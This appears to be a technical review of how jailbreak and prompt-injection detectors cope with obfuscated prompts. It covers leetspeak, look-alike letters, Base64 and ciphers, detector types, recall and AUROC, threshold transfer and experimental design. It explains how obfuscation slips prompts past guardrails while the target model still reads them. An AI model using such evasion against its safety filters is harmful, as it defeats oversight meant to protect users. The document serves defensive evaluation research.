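# How jailbreak detectors trained on mild obfuscation perform on heavier obfuscation

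## Obfuscated jailbreak prompts and the detectors that screen them

A jailbreak prompt is written to make a language model produce what its safety training should make it refuse. Companies that deploy these models often add a detector as a further defence, which labels each prompt as an attack or as benign. A detector used this way is called a guardrail. Attackers respond by obfuscating their prompts, which means changing the surface of the text to hide its content from the detector while the target model can still recover it. They might swap letters for digits, insert odd symbols or encode the whole text. Detectors learn from examples that may contain only light obfuscation, so it matters whether a detector that can handle a few altered letters can also handle many.

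An obfuscated jailbreak succeeds only if the guardrail returns "allow" and the model's response still meets the attacker's harmful objective, according to Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak guardrails. This limits how heavily an attacker can usefully disguise a prompt, since text too scrambled for the target model to read may get past the detector but won't produce a harmful response. The attacker needs a prompt that the target can read but the detector can't. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes a similar gap inside the target model, where an encoded prompt can fall outside the safety training but within the much broader training that gave the model its abilities. A detector's training data may also differ from that of the model it protects, as Zychlinski and Kainan (2025) point out in *Broken-Token*.

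### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Some of the evidence on obfuscation concerns a related attack, prompt injection, in which an instruction hidden in text a model processes is meant to override what its user or developer asked. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a taxonomy of injections, defines a jailbreak by its goal (forbidden content) and target (safety training), and an injection by how it works (untrusted text overrides a trusted instruction). Many attacks are both, but text that makes a translation tool emit code is only an injection. A role-play plea for forbidden content, sent to a model with no system prompt, is only a jailbreak because there is no instruction to override.

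A prompt injection may contain nothing harmful to recognise. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) describes the problem as "instruction-boundary confusion" rather than harmful text. Replacing letters with digits garbles the word "ignore" as easily as the name of a weapon, so experiments on injection detectors show how well a classifier reads altered text, but they show much less about whether it can still recognise a harmful request.

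Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, tested the same systems on injection and jailbreak detection and found large differences between the two. PIGuard, a small dedicated detector, caught 92.1% of attacks on two injection datasets and wrongly flagged 0.3% of benign prompts. On jailbreak datasets it caught 72.7% and wrongly flagged 58.5%. The general-purpose model gpt-oss-120b did better on jailbreaks, catching 88.2% of them and 69.2% of injections, though it was instructed to look for harm, with no mention of injection. Part of PIGuard's gap arises because the jailbreak sets include harmless requests in jailbreak wrapping, and the benchmark counts a flag on one of those as a false alarm.

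### Types of detector

The simplest detectors count words. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for injection detectors, includes one built from TF-IDF and logistic regression. TF-IDF multiplies the number of times a term occurs in a prompt by a factor that grows with the term's rarity, roughly log(*N*/*n*) when *n* of the *N* training prompts contain it. Logistic regression learns a weight for each term, adds up the weighted values and converts the sum into a probability. This detector uses single words and adjacent word pairs, and drops any term that occurs in only one training prompt. A misspelling therefore contributes nothing to the score unless it occurs in at least two training prompts.

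To build a fine-tuned encoder, developers take a model such as BERT, which has already learned from ordinary text to represent each word in context, and train it further on prompts labelled as attacks or benign. *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* (2026) contrasts such purpose-trained detectors with generic moderation services, which screen for toxic content and may miss subtler jailbreaks. *PIDS-Bench* fine-tunes two encoders, DistilBERT (a compressed version of BERT) and the newer DeBERTa-v3.

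Guardrail language models are larger and generate their verdict as text. Some, like Meta's Llama Guard, were trained for this purpose, while others are general models instructed to judge prompts. Waibl and colleagues asked general models to output 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a benign one. On jailbreak detection, these took, at the median, 37 times as long per prompt as the dedicated detectors. They should have an advantage with encoded text, since a model that can decode a prompt can judge its contents, but it may not decode the prompt when asked for a one-digit answer.

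An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations instead of the text. If those activations encode the meaning of a disguised prompt, a probe might detect it even when the text looks unfamiliar. However, *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) argues that a probe fixed at one layer loses robustness because the most informative layers vary between models, and even between prompts within one model.

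Perplexity filters need no examples of attacks. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, where tokens are the short pieces of text the model reads. Gibberish scores high, and the filter blocks anything above a threshold. According to Wang and colleagues, the early filters were limited to attacks that append an optimised string of unreadable characters. Zychlinski and Kainan found that perplexity from three small models did not clearly separate plain prompts from encoded ones, though they were arguing for a rival filter that counts characters per token. Heavier obfuscation ought to affect a perplexity filter differently from a word-count classifier, because it removes the words the classifier knows but can also raise the perplexity of the text.

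### Recall, false-positive rate and AUROC

Most detectors output a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which a prompt counts as an attack. Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of attacks that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of benign prompts that it flags. AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign prompt. An AUROC of 0.5 means chance and 1.0 means perfect ranking.

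Suppose four attacks score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and four benign prompts score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, recall is 3/4 and the false-positive rate is 1/4. The attack scores higher in fifteen of the sixteen possible pairs of an attack and a benign prompt, so AUROC is 0.94. Now suppose that obfuscating all eight prompts halves their scores. The ranking stays the same, so AUROC is still 0.94, but no score reaches 0.5 and recall drops to zero. A detector's AUROC can therefore hold steady under obfuscation even though the detector misses every attack at its deployed threshold.

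Recall is hard to interpret without the false-positive rate on benign text obfuscated in the same way. In tests by Waibl and colleagues, PIGuard flagged 79.5% of encoded harmful prompts but also 79.0% of encoded benign ones. It was reacting to the encoding and could barely tell the two groups apart.

Thresholds also transfer poorly between datasets. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) examines a middle-layer probe that separated one benchmark's harmful prompts from its benign ones with an AUROC of 0.933. At its chosen threshold, the probe falsely flagged 1.8% of the text used to set that threshold, but 26% of the benchmark's benign prompts. It blocked 89% of plain harmful prompts and none of 300 that an adaptive attack had modified. A second probe, on an early layer, had an AUROC of only 0.643 for separating harmful from benign prompts, but 0.866 for separating two collections of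 harmless text. A high AUROC may therefore reflect differences between two sets of prompts that have nothing to do with harm.

### Kinds and strengths of obfuscation

The kind of obfuscation is the type of change applied. The main ones look like this on a harmless phrase.

| Kind | "water the plants" becomes |
|---|---|
| Case changes | wAtEr tHe pLaNtS |
| Typos | watre the plnats |
| Leetspeak (digits for letters) | w4t3r th3 pl4nt5 |
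| Look-alike letters | wаter the plаnts (each "a" is Cyrillic) |
| Zero-width characters | water the plants (on screen; invisible characters sit between the letters) |
| Encoding (Base64) | d2F0ZXIgdGhlIHBsYW50cw== |
| Cipher (each letter moved three places) | zdwhu wkh sodqwv |

Authors classify obfuscation methods differently. NIST puts Base64 under "special encoding" and groups leetspeak with the ROT13 cipher as character transformations. Waibl and colleagues put all three under "encoding" and report a single figure for the category. That figure would not show whether a detector caught every Base64 string but missed all the leetspeak.

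Obfuscation strength is how much a given kind alters the prompt. Here is one sentence in leetspeak at three strengths.

| Version | Letters changed (of 36) | Words intact (of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Please wat3r the tomato plants bef0re noon | 2 (6%) | 5 |
| Pl3ase w4ter th3 t0mato pl4nts bef0re n0on | 7 (19%) | 0 |
| P13453 w473r 7h3 70m470 p14n75 b3f0r3 n00n | 24 (67%) | 0 |

A person reads the second version about as easily as the first, but a detector that counts whole words does as badly on the second as on the third, because neither contains any word in its vocabulary.

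### What altered characters do to tokens

A tokeniser splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary before an encoder or larger language model processes it. One common method, byte-pair encoding, builds that vocabulary by starting from single bytes and repeatedly merging the most frequent adjacent pair in a large body of text. Common words become single tokens, while rare strings remain split into several tokens.

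A toy tokeniser that has learned the merges *e* + *r*, *w* + *a*, *t* + *er* and *wa* + *ter*, in that order, turns "water" into one token. Given "wat3r", it can still form *wa*, but the digit blocks *er* and the later merges that depend on it, leaving four tokens (*wa*, *t*, *3*, *r*). "w4ter" becomes three tokens (*w*, *4*, *ter*) and "w473r" becomes five single characters. Whatever the detector learned about the token *water* no longer applies directly. It has to recognise the word from fragments that appeared in its training data mostly in other settings, such as product codes or passwords, and seldom or never in this order.

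Real tokenisers behave similarly on a larger scale. Zychlinski and Kainan ran GPT-4o's tokeniser on 613 characters of Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech and got 128 tokens. After a cipher moved each letter three places, the same number of characters took 294 tokens. The DistilBERT detector in *PIDS-Bench* has a limit of 256 tokens, so a prompt that fits in plain form may be too long once ciphered, although DistilBERT's own tokeniser would give somewhat different counts. The excess is usually cut off, which means the detector would classify the prompt without its ending.

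### Measuring strength

The share of characters changed is the most direct measure of how heavily a prompt is obfuscated. It works tolerably well within one kind of obfuscation, but it does not closely track changes in the tokens. "wat3r" and "w4ter" each have one letter in five changed, yet the toy tokeniser split the first into four pieces and the second into three. Capitalising every letter can leave the tokens entirely unchanged. The DistilBERT model in *PIDS-Bench* is the "uncased" version, which converts all text to lower case first, so it receives the same input either way. A tokeniser that preserves case would produce a quite different sequence. The share is also ambiguous for reversed text, which has a new character at nearly every position but contains all the original characters.

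Some experiments measure obfuscation by how many changes a prompt combines. Waibl and colleagues used a framework that layers "primitives" (such as an encoding, a fictional setting, or a past-tense rewording) on ten harmful requests and one benign one. The median recall of the five dedicated detectors rose from 58.9% with one primitive to 64.1% with two and 78.8% with three or more. Their median false-positive rate also rose, from 51.7% to 58.4% to 76.6%. By this measure, the detectors caught more harmful prompts when the disguise was heavier, but they also flagged most harmless prompts in the same disguise. These results are weak evidence about character changes, because many of the primitives change how a request is framed and not how it is spelled. The count also doesn't capture how heavily each primitive alters the text, since a few typos and a full Base64 encoding each count as one.

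The third measure of strength is the distance between the embeddings of the original prompt and the altered one, often calculated as one minus the cosine of the angle between them. Embeddings are vectors that a language model computes so that similar texts lie close together. This measure comes closer to what a neural detector responds to, but the distance depends on which model computes the embeddings. Damianakis and Psounis note that a generic sentence encoder places text by its meaning and topic, which need not match how an attack is built. With an encoder that tolerates typos, the distance for a misspelt prompt will be small, even if the detector under test has a different tokeniser and cannot interpret the prompt. The distance can also be small for a plain-English paraphrase that replaces most of the characters.

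The same prompt can count as heavily obfuscated on one measure and lightly obfuscated on another. A fully capitalised sentence scores near the maximum for characters changed, but it scores one for the number of changes combined and zero for distance from the original under an uncased encoder, which ignores capitalisation. Comparisons are safest within a single kind of obfuscation, with the measure named. None of the three measures reliably shows whether a Base64 string is more strongly obfuscated than a sentence with a typo in every word.

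## How generalisation from mild to heavy obfuscation is tested

The most direct test would be to train a detector at one obfuscation strength and test it at several others, changing nothing else. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have done this for jailbreak detectors. Researchers have run similarly designed experiments, but they varied the kind of attack, its date or its source instead.

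*BASIS* (2026), which develops probes for detecting prompt injections, has the closest design to a test of training on mild obfuscation and testing on heavy. It sorts injections into six types, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions and fake completions of the original task. For each type, it trains a separate probe on the model Qwen3-8B using only clean text and that type, then tests the probe on all six. When the training and test types differed, the probes' log-loss was typically between 0.15 and 0.27. Log-loss penalises confident mistakes, and a detector that always gave a probability of 50% would score 0.69, so the probes transferred well. However, the six types differ mainly in how they present the injected command, which is a different problem from garbled spelling.

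*ContiGuard* (2026) fine-tunes a toxicity detector on one of nine character alterations, such as inserted symbols, repeated letters or swapped letters, and tests it on the others. This varies the kind of obfuscation but not its strength. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) holds out whole types of jailbreak when training a BERT classifier. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) finds that detectors trained at one point in time do poorly against newer jailbreaks.

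*Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (2025) tests a defence on prompts altered by word scrambling, random capitals and character noise. A parameter, σ, controls how much of each alteration is applied. The experiment generated 5,000 variants of each of 159 harmful prompts, all at σ = 0.25. Repeating it at other values of σ would give the range of strengths that the direct test needs, but the three alterations would increase together, making their effects hard to separate.

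### The train-by-test table

The experimenter first pairs each harmful prompt with a benign one on the same theme. Without this pairing, a detector could separate harmful from benign prompts by topic, and its score would reflect how well obfuscation hides the topic. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of how models respond to encoded prompts, takes such pairs from JailbreakBench, a public collection.

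The tester next chooses a kind of obfuscation and a few strengths, say 10%, 30% and 60% of letters changed, and applies every strength to every prompt in both classes. Higher strengths may not be harder for the detector, so this is worth checking. *INCONVENIENT* (2026), a benchmark for distribution shift in tabular data, counts a severity setting as useful only if performance falls steadily as the setting rises and the range of difficulty is broad. One of its own settings failed that check. Random capitalisation could fail it too. With a tokeniser that preserves case, capitalising half the letters of a word may lower performance more than capitalising all of them, because fully capitalised words are common in ordinary text.

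The experimenter then trains one detector per level, using the same architecture and number of examples. Training sets of different sizes make the results hard to interpret. In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, holding out the most common type of jailbreak also left the classifier with the smallest training set, so part of the variation between types came from the amount of data. Each detector also needs several training runs with different random seeds. *PIDS-Bench* trained its DeBERTa detector five times with identical settings, and the threshold that worked best on validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904.

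Every detector then faces every level. The table below shows how the results might look, with invented recall figures.

| Trained on | Tested on plain | Tested on mild (10%) | Tested on medium (30%) | Tested on heavy (60%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 95% | 75% | 45% | 20% |
| Mild | 94% | 90% | 68% | 40% |
| Medium | 90% | 88% | 82% | 62% |
| Heavy | 78% | 76% | 75% | 70% |

The diagonal shows recall when the training and test strengths match. It falls from 95% to 70% because heavy obfuscation destroys information, which makes detection harder even for a detector trained on it. The cells above the diagonal show recall for detectors tested on heavier obfuscation than they were trained on. In this example, the mild-trained detector drops from 90% on mild prompts to 40% on heavy ones. A heavy-trained detector reaches only 70% on heavy prompts, so 20 points of that 50-point drop can be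 attributed to the difficulty of the text. The other 30 points are due to training on mild obfuscation instead of heavy.

Entries below the diagonal show how detectors perform on lighter obfuscation than they were trained on. A detector trained only on heavy leetspeak may do poorly on mild prompts, even though they retain more of the original text, because its training data contained few normal words. The clean column gives results on plain prompts, which show how training on obfuscation affects performance against ordinary jailbreaks. Here the figure falls from 95% to 78%, and an operator whose traffic is mostly plain text might reasonably find that drop too large.

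*Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a table like this for detectors of machine-written text, with four benchmarks in place of four strengths. Its results show why detectors should be compared down a column as well as along a row. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a detector trained on the MIRAGE benchmark had a recall of 78.4% on MIRAGE and 89.1% on another benchmark, IntelLabs. Read along the row, the detector seems to improve when the data shifts, but the column shows that a detector trained on IntelLabs reached 99.9% on the same test. The first detector scored higher on IntelLabs because IntelLabs is easier. The two detectors also differ in size and amount of training data, which the direct test would have to keep the same. Transfer was much weaker in the other direction, where the IntelLabs detector had a recall of only 26.2% on MIRAGE, so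 results from heavy to mild obfuscation are a poor guide to results from mild to heavy.

Some evidence also suggests that trying to improve a detector's performance on one kind of attack can worsen it on others. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 stored reference prompts, half of them malicious. On Llama-3, it missed nearly all prompts from SAA, an attack family that appends an optimised string to the request. Replacing 200 of the malicious references with SAA-style prompts raised recall on SAA from 0.2% to 100%, but lowered mean recall on the eleven other families from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered recall on SAA from 43.8% to 32.4% and mean recall on the others from 47.2% to 9.5%. A developer who added heavy obfuscation to a detector's training and tested it only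 on heavily obfuscated prompts would miss any similar loss on milder ones.

### Seed prompts and benign prompts

One prompt yields a plain version and several obfuscated ones. If the detector is trained on the mild version and tested on the heavy one, it may recognise the prompt without having learned anything general about obfuscation, since methods such as leetspeak preserve word lengths, spacing and punctuation. *PIDS-Bench* avoids this by assigning every paraphrase and obfuscated version of a source prompt to the same partition. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) uses a stricter split that holds out the whole dataset a prompt came from.

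Overlap between training and test data is harder to rule out when someone else trained the detector. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) audits two prompt-injection detectors whose developers published enough about their training data to allow a check. For one of them, PIGuard, the audit standardises spacing and case, then searches the training data for the first 80 characters of every attack string in a test benchmark. This search would miss a leetspeak copy of the same string, so the mild-to-heavy test would have to search for the original seed prompts instead of their obfuscated versions.

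The test set should include obfuscated benign prompts as well as obfuscated attacks. The obfuscated set in *PIDS-Bench* contains 405 attacks and no benign prompts, so a detector that flagged all unusual text would score perfectly on it. False positive rates can be far higher on altered text than on clean text. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports rates of 13.9% on altered benign requests and 1.6% on clean ones in its Russian test set. Training data also needs obfuscated benign examples, because a detector that sees obfuscation only in harmful examples can learn to treat obfuscation itself as a sign of harm. To prevent this, *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) applies the same wrappers to the harmful and benign examples in each pair.

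Some obfuscated prompts include a template, such as a sentence asking the model to decode what follows. A detector may react to the template rather than the encoded text. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* separates the two effects with a "scaffold" condition, which places the same template around unaltered text. Comparing plain prompts with encoded ones without this condition would count the template's effect as part of the encoding's effect. The study measures refusals by language models, but the control works equally well for detectors.

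### Setting the threshold

In deployment, the operator chooses a threshold before knowing how heavily future attackers will obfuscate their prompts. The test should therefore fix the threshold on held-out data from the training obfuscation level and use it unchanged at every test level. For a false-positive limit of 1%, the threshold is the score that 99% of the benign prompts in the held-out data fall at or below. This set has to be large, because with 200 benign prompts the threshold depends on only the few highest scores.

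Tehabsim and colleagues show that a fixed threshold can transfer badly even without obfuscation. They set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and then applied them to real users' prompts from ToxicChat. MTK's false-positive rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model it ran on. The Dolly prompts scored lower than the ToxicChat prompts, which made the thresholds too low. The small calibration set wasn't the main reason, because calibrating on equally small samples of ToxicChat gave lower false-positive rates.

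Resetting the threshold on real traffic cut the false-positive rate on Llama-2 from 23.6% to 5.4%, but MTK's mean recall fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. Much of the apparent recall had come from a threshold that flagged too many prompts overall. An obfuscation experiment should report each result twice, once with the frozen threshold and once with a threshold reset on benign prompts from the test level. The frozen threshold shows the performance an operator would get, and comparing it with the reset threshold shows how much of the failure the operator could repair by recalibrating, assuming they could collect suitable benign examples.

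*Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes three ways a distribution shift can break a harmfulness score. Harmful prompts may stop ranking above benign ones. The ranking may hold while the scores stop matching the probability of harm, so that a score of 0.8 no longer means an 80% chance. Or both may hold while a threshold chosen earlier ends up in the wrong place. In one test, a threshold set from benign prompts caught 3% of the attacks in a jailbreak dataset after the benign prompts shifted. The best available threshold would have caught only 25%, so the badly placed threshold explains just part of the failure.

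### A worked example

Suppose a detector's scores for plain benign prompts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.33 gives a false-positive rate of 1%. Attack scores have the same spread, with a mean of 4 for plain attacks, 3 for mildly obfuscated ones and 1.5 for heavily obfuscated ones.

The threshold lies 1.67 standard deviations below the mean score for plain attacks, which gives a recall of 95%. It lies 0.67 standard deviations below the mean for mild attacks, where recall is 75%, and 0.83 standard deviations above the mean for heavy attacks, where recall is only 20%.

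AUROC falls much more slowly. The difference between a random attack score and a random benign score is normally distributed with a standard deviation of √2, so AUROC is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the gap between the means divided by √2. This probability is 0.998 for plain attacks, 0.983 for mild ones and 0.856 for heavy ones. AUROC can therefore look good even when the detector misses four in five heavy attacks.

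So far, the benign prompts have kept their original scores. If obfuscation changes their scores too, the same 20% recall can arise in different ways.

| Test condition | Mean score, benign | Mean score, attacks | Recall | False positives | AUROC | Recall after resetting to 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 4 | 95% | 1% | 0.998 | 95% |
| Mild, benign scores unchanged | 0 | 3 | 75% | 1% | 0.983 | 75% |
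| Heavy, benign scores unchanged | 0 | 1.5 | 20% | 1% | 0.856 | 20% |
| Heavy, benign scores up by 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 20% | 20% | 0.5 | 1% |
| Heavy, benign scores down by 2.5 | −2.5 | 1.5 | 20% | close to 0% | 0.998 | 95% |

If obfuscation raises benign scores by 1.5, the false-positive rate rises to 20%, the same as recall, and the detector can no longer tell heavily obfuscated attacks from heavily obfuscated benign prompts. An experimenter who compared those attacks with unobfuscated benign prompts would still get an AUROC of 0.856, but would be measuring the detector's response to obfuscation.

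If obfuscation lowers every score by 2.5, their ranking stays the same, and moving the threshold from 2.33 to −0.17 restores recall to 95%. With the threshold kept at 2.33, recall is 20% in all three heavy conditions, so recall alone can't show whether the detector needs a new threshold or retraining.

Real scores often don't fit this model. Tehabsim and colleagues found that a normal model with equal spreads overstated recall in several cases where AUROC was high. On Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for SAA and a measured false-positive rate of 3.2%. The normal model would predict a recall of about 55% from those figures, but the true value was 0.2%. Scores can also cluster just below a threshold. On Llama-2, recall on SAA jumped from 11.4% to 100% as the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. Results at a single threshold could therefore suggest that a detector fails completely at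 an obfuscation level when its scores fall only just short, so it is worth plotting recall across a range of low false-positive rates.

### Averages and the worst level

An attacker can choose the obfuscation level that works best, so average recall over all levels may be too generous a measure. MTK's mean recall on Llama-3 was 74.2% across twelve attack families, even though its recall on one of them, SAA, was 0.2%. In the invented table above, the detector trained on mild obfuscation averages 73% recall but catches 40% at its worst level. The 40% matters more to an operator who expects deliberate evasion. For accidental noise, such as typos from ordinary users, an average weighted by how often each level occurs makes more sense.

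The result at the worst level is also noisy, because with several levels and a small test set at each, one of them will look bad by chance. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* dealt with a similar problem in comparing the highest and lowest refusal rates among four models. It simulated the gap that four identical models would show with 100 prompts each, and in one condition the median gap was 10 percentage points. A similar simulation for detectors would assume equal recall at every level and estimate how low the worst result would usually fall. Only a result clearly below that estimate would be good evidence that a detector is weak at a particular obfuscation strength.

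### When heavier obfuscation changes the right label

All of this assumes that an obfuscated attack is still an attack. The literature on distribution shift separates changes in the input from changes in the correct label. *Dataset Shifts*, an online guide, follows the categories in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012). Under covariate shift, the distribution of prompts, P(*x*), changes, but the probability of each label given the prompt, P(*y* | *x*), stays the same. Under concept shift, P(*y* | *x*) changes.

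Light leetspeak is close to pure covariate shift, because the spelling is unfamiliar but the request means the same thing and any capable model can read it. Under heavier obfuscation, the target model may be unable to recover the request. Experimenters usually copy the label from the original prompt, so the heavily obfuscated set could contain many prompts that are labelled as attacks but that a sensible detector would not flag. Recall would then fall for reasons unrelated to generalisation.

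The correct label can also depend on the target model. A Base64 string that hides a harmful request is an attack only if the model can decode it. A detector trained on labels chosen for a model that can't decode Base64 would face concept shift when used with one that can, even though the strings were identical.

Obfuscation at the strengths researchers use can make prompts unreadable to the target model. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) gave five open-weight models 2,100 prompts in seven surface forms and separated comprehension failures from safe handling in the 10,500 responses. Leetspeak, encoded wrappers and mixtures of changes reduced harmful compliance almost to zero but sharply increased comprehension failures. Emoji and invisible characters left comprehension largely intact. For these five models, many of the leetspeak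 and encoded prompts were probably poor tests of a detector, because the models couldn't have acted on them. More capable models may read the same text easily.

In *Defense Against the Dark Prompts*, 26,946 of the 795,000 altered prompts (3.4%) got a harmful response from Llama-3-8B. The rest may have been unreadable, or the model may have understood and refused them. A detector's recall on the full set could differ a good deal from its recall on those that got a harmful response.

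A simple readability check is to obfuscate benign prompts, ask the target model to restate them and compare the restatements with the originals. This avoids using harmful output as the measure, since whether a response counts as harmful can depend on the standard applied. When Tehabsim and colleagues manually checked 40 responses that an automated judge had marked as harmful, only three met a stricter standard of actionable harm.

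Removing unreadable prompts can bias the comparison between obfuscation levels. If only short, simple prompts remain at the heavy level while all prompts remain at the mild level, the two levels contain different requests. The experimenter can restrict the main comparison to requests that remain readable at every level and report recall on the full set separately.

### The domain-adaptation bound

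Learning theory has a general result about training on one distribution and testing on another. Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked under what conditions a classifier trained on source data should perform well on target data. Here, the source might be mildly obfuscated prompts and the target heavily obfuscated ones. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) gives their bound in this form:

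εₜ(h) ≤ εₛ(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The left side is the error of a detector *h* on the target, meaning the share of heavy prompts it labels wrongly. The first term on the right is its error on the source.

The term *d*(S, T) is the HΔH-divergence, where H is the set of all detectors that the training procedure could produce. It is twice the largest change, across all pairs of detectors in H, in how often a pair disagrees on mild prompts compared with heavy ones. The divergence is zero if every pair disagrees equally often on both levels, and reaches its maximum of 2 if some pair always agrees on mild prompts and always disagrees on heavy ones.

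The last term, λ, is the smallest combined error on the two levels that any single detector in H can achieve. It is small if one detector could handle both mild and heavy prompts, even if training on mild prompts alone would not find that detector. Prompts that keep the label "attack" after becoming unreadable would tend to raise λ, because no detector can reliably predict the label from text that no longer shows an attack.

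The target error can be small even when the bound is large. Suppose H contains one detector that ignores digits inside words and another that flags any prompt containing them. On plain text the two always agree. On leetspeak, with equal numbers of attacks and benign prompts, they disagree about nearly every benign prompt. Half the divergence is then about 0.5 or more, and the bound permits an error rate no better than guessing. If training produced the first detector, it could be just as accurate on leetspeak as on plain text, whereas the second would wrongly flag almost every benign prompt. The bound is consistent with both outcomes, and only a test on the obfuscated prompts can distinguish them.

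*An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) therefore overstates the result when it concludes that a source classifier will generalise less when the divergence and λ are larger. Larger values only weaken the theorem's guarantee. The divergence may also differ little between mild and heavy obfuscation. A flexible enough detector could distinguish plain text from leetspeak almost perfectly once a few digits appear inside words, so the divergence from plain text might already be near its maximum at the mild level.

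A small divergence doesn't guarantee success either, because a classifier with low error on both source and target may not exist (*A survey on domain adaptation theory*, 2020). For example, a filter that replaced every prompt with the same blank string would bring the divergence to zero but leave the detector with nothing to classify. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) notes that methods that alter the data's representation also implicitly change λ. This applies to any defence that cleans up obfuscated text before classifying it, because the cleaning may remove the evidence of harm along with the disguise.

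Experimenters can roughly estimate λ from the train-by-test table by adding a detector trained on all the levels at once. For a given pair of mild and heavy levels, λ is at most the sum of this detector's errors on the two, apart from sampling error. If the sum is low, one detector can handle both strengths, so a mild-trained detector that fails on heavy prompts has failed to generalise. A high sum may mean that the heavy prompts are too damaged for this type of detector to classify, or that the pooled training went badly.

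## Fixed detectors under rising perturbation

Testing a fixed detector on increasingly strong perturbations fills in one row of the train-by-test table. It shows how performance falls, but not how much of the loss a detector trained on heavier obfuscation would avoid. The clearest examples come from related problems. Researchers have shifted a toxicity classifier's inputs by increasing amounts, and have added increasing numbers of look-alike letters to text that detectors check for machine authorship. A large study tested guardrails on harmful prompts, but applied most of its perturbations at only one strength.

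### Noise added to embeddings

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, asked whether a safety classifier still works after a developer updates the language model that supplies its embeddings. They trained a classifier, froze it, and simulated an update by perturbing the embeddings of its test examples. They didn't change the text, so the results are only indirect evidence about obfuscated prompts.

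The data were 10,000 comments from news sites, half of them rated toxic by crowdworkers. A small Qwen model turned each comment into a vector of 896 or 1,024 numbers, scaled to length 1, and a logistic regression learned to separate toxic comments from the rest. The perturbed embedding is

z′ = (z + ε) / ‖z + ε‖

where z is the original embedding, ε is the perturbation and the division restores the length to 1. A parameter σ sets the size of ε, and the study used three variants:

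- Gaussian drift adds an independent random number with standard deviation σ to every coordinate.
- Directional drift adds the same vector, of length σ, to every comment's embedding.
- Subspace drift adds nothing. It mixes each embedding with a randomly rotated copy of itself, and the mixing angle is σ × 90°.

The AUROC fell abruptly. The last column below shows how far Gaussian noise of each size would rotate a typical 896-dimensional embedding, as calculated from the formula.

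| σ | Reported AUROC | Angle turned by Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 to 0.90 | 0° |
| Below 0.01 | Less than 5% lower | Up to 17° |
| 0.02 | About 0.50 | 31° |
| 0.028 | 0.498 | 40° |
| 0.10 | 0.50 to 0.52 | 72° |

At the largest σ, all three variants scored between roughly 0.46 and 0.52. Taken at face value, performance drops so sharply that a classifier that passed a test at σ = 0.01 would be useless at twice that strength.

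The failure was also hard to see from the classifier's output. Accuracy fell to 51.7%, but mean confidence (the probability the classifier gave its chosen label) only fell from 0.85 to 0.73. Noise can push a score across the decision boundary without reducing its magnitude, and logistic regression converts any score of large magnitude into a confident probability, whether the label is right or wrong. Sahoo and colleagues counted an error as confident if the wrong label got a probability above 0.8. They report that 72% of errors were confident and that these made up 38.4% of the test set. The two figures are slightly inconsistent, because 72% of the errors at 51.7% accuracy would be 34.8% of the test set. Either way, the classifier was confidently wrong about more than a third of the comments.

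The sharp drop in performance deserves some suspicion because the noise in the Gaussian variant was far from mild. Sahoo and colleagues describe σ = 0.02 as a drift of about 1°, which is correct for the directional variant. In the Gaussian variant, σ applies to each coordinate separately, so the noise has a total length of about 0.02 × √896, or 0.6, compared with 1 for the embedding. Noise of that length turns the embedding by about 31°.

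Directional drift should have done almost no damage to AUROC, because it adds nearly the same amount to every comment's score and so leaves the ranking almost intact. It could still ruin recall at a fixed threshold. AUROC also falls faster under Gaussian noise than the formula predicts. Independent noise adds variance to the scores within each class, and that variance grows with σ². If the scores are roughly normal, noise that lowers AUROC by 5% at σ = 0.01 should leave it near 0.7 at σ = 0.028 and near 0.56 at σ = 0.10. The stated set-up doesn't explain a fall to chance at σ = 0.028, so the exact σ at which AUROC collapses is poor evidence about other linear classifiers. According to the paper's appendix, real updates may cause a different kind of drift.

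Real model updates do seem to harm detectors less. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: a chat model and a reasoning model trained on another model's outputs. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one turned by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUROC on the XSTest test set changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. A linear probe's score changes only when an embedding moves along the probe's weight vector, so even large movements in other directions don't affect it.

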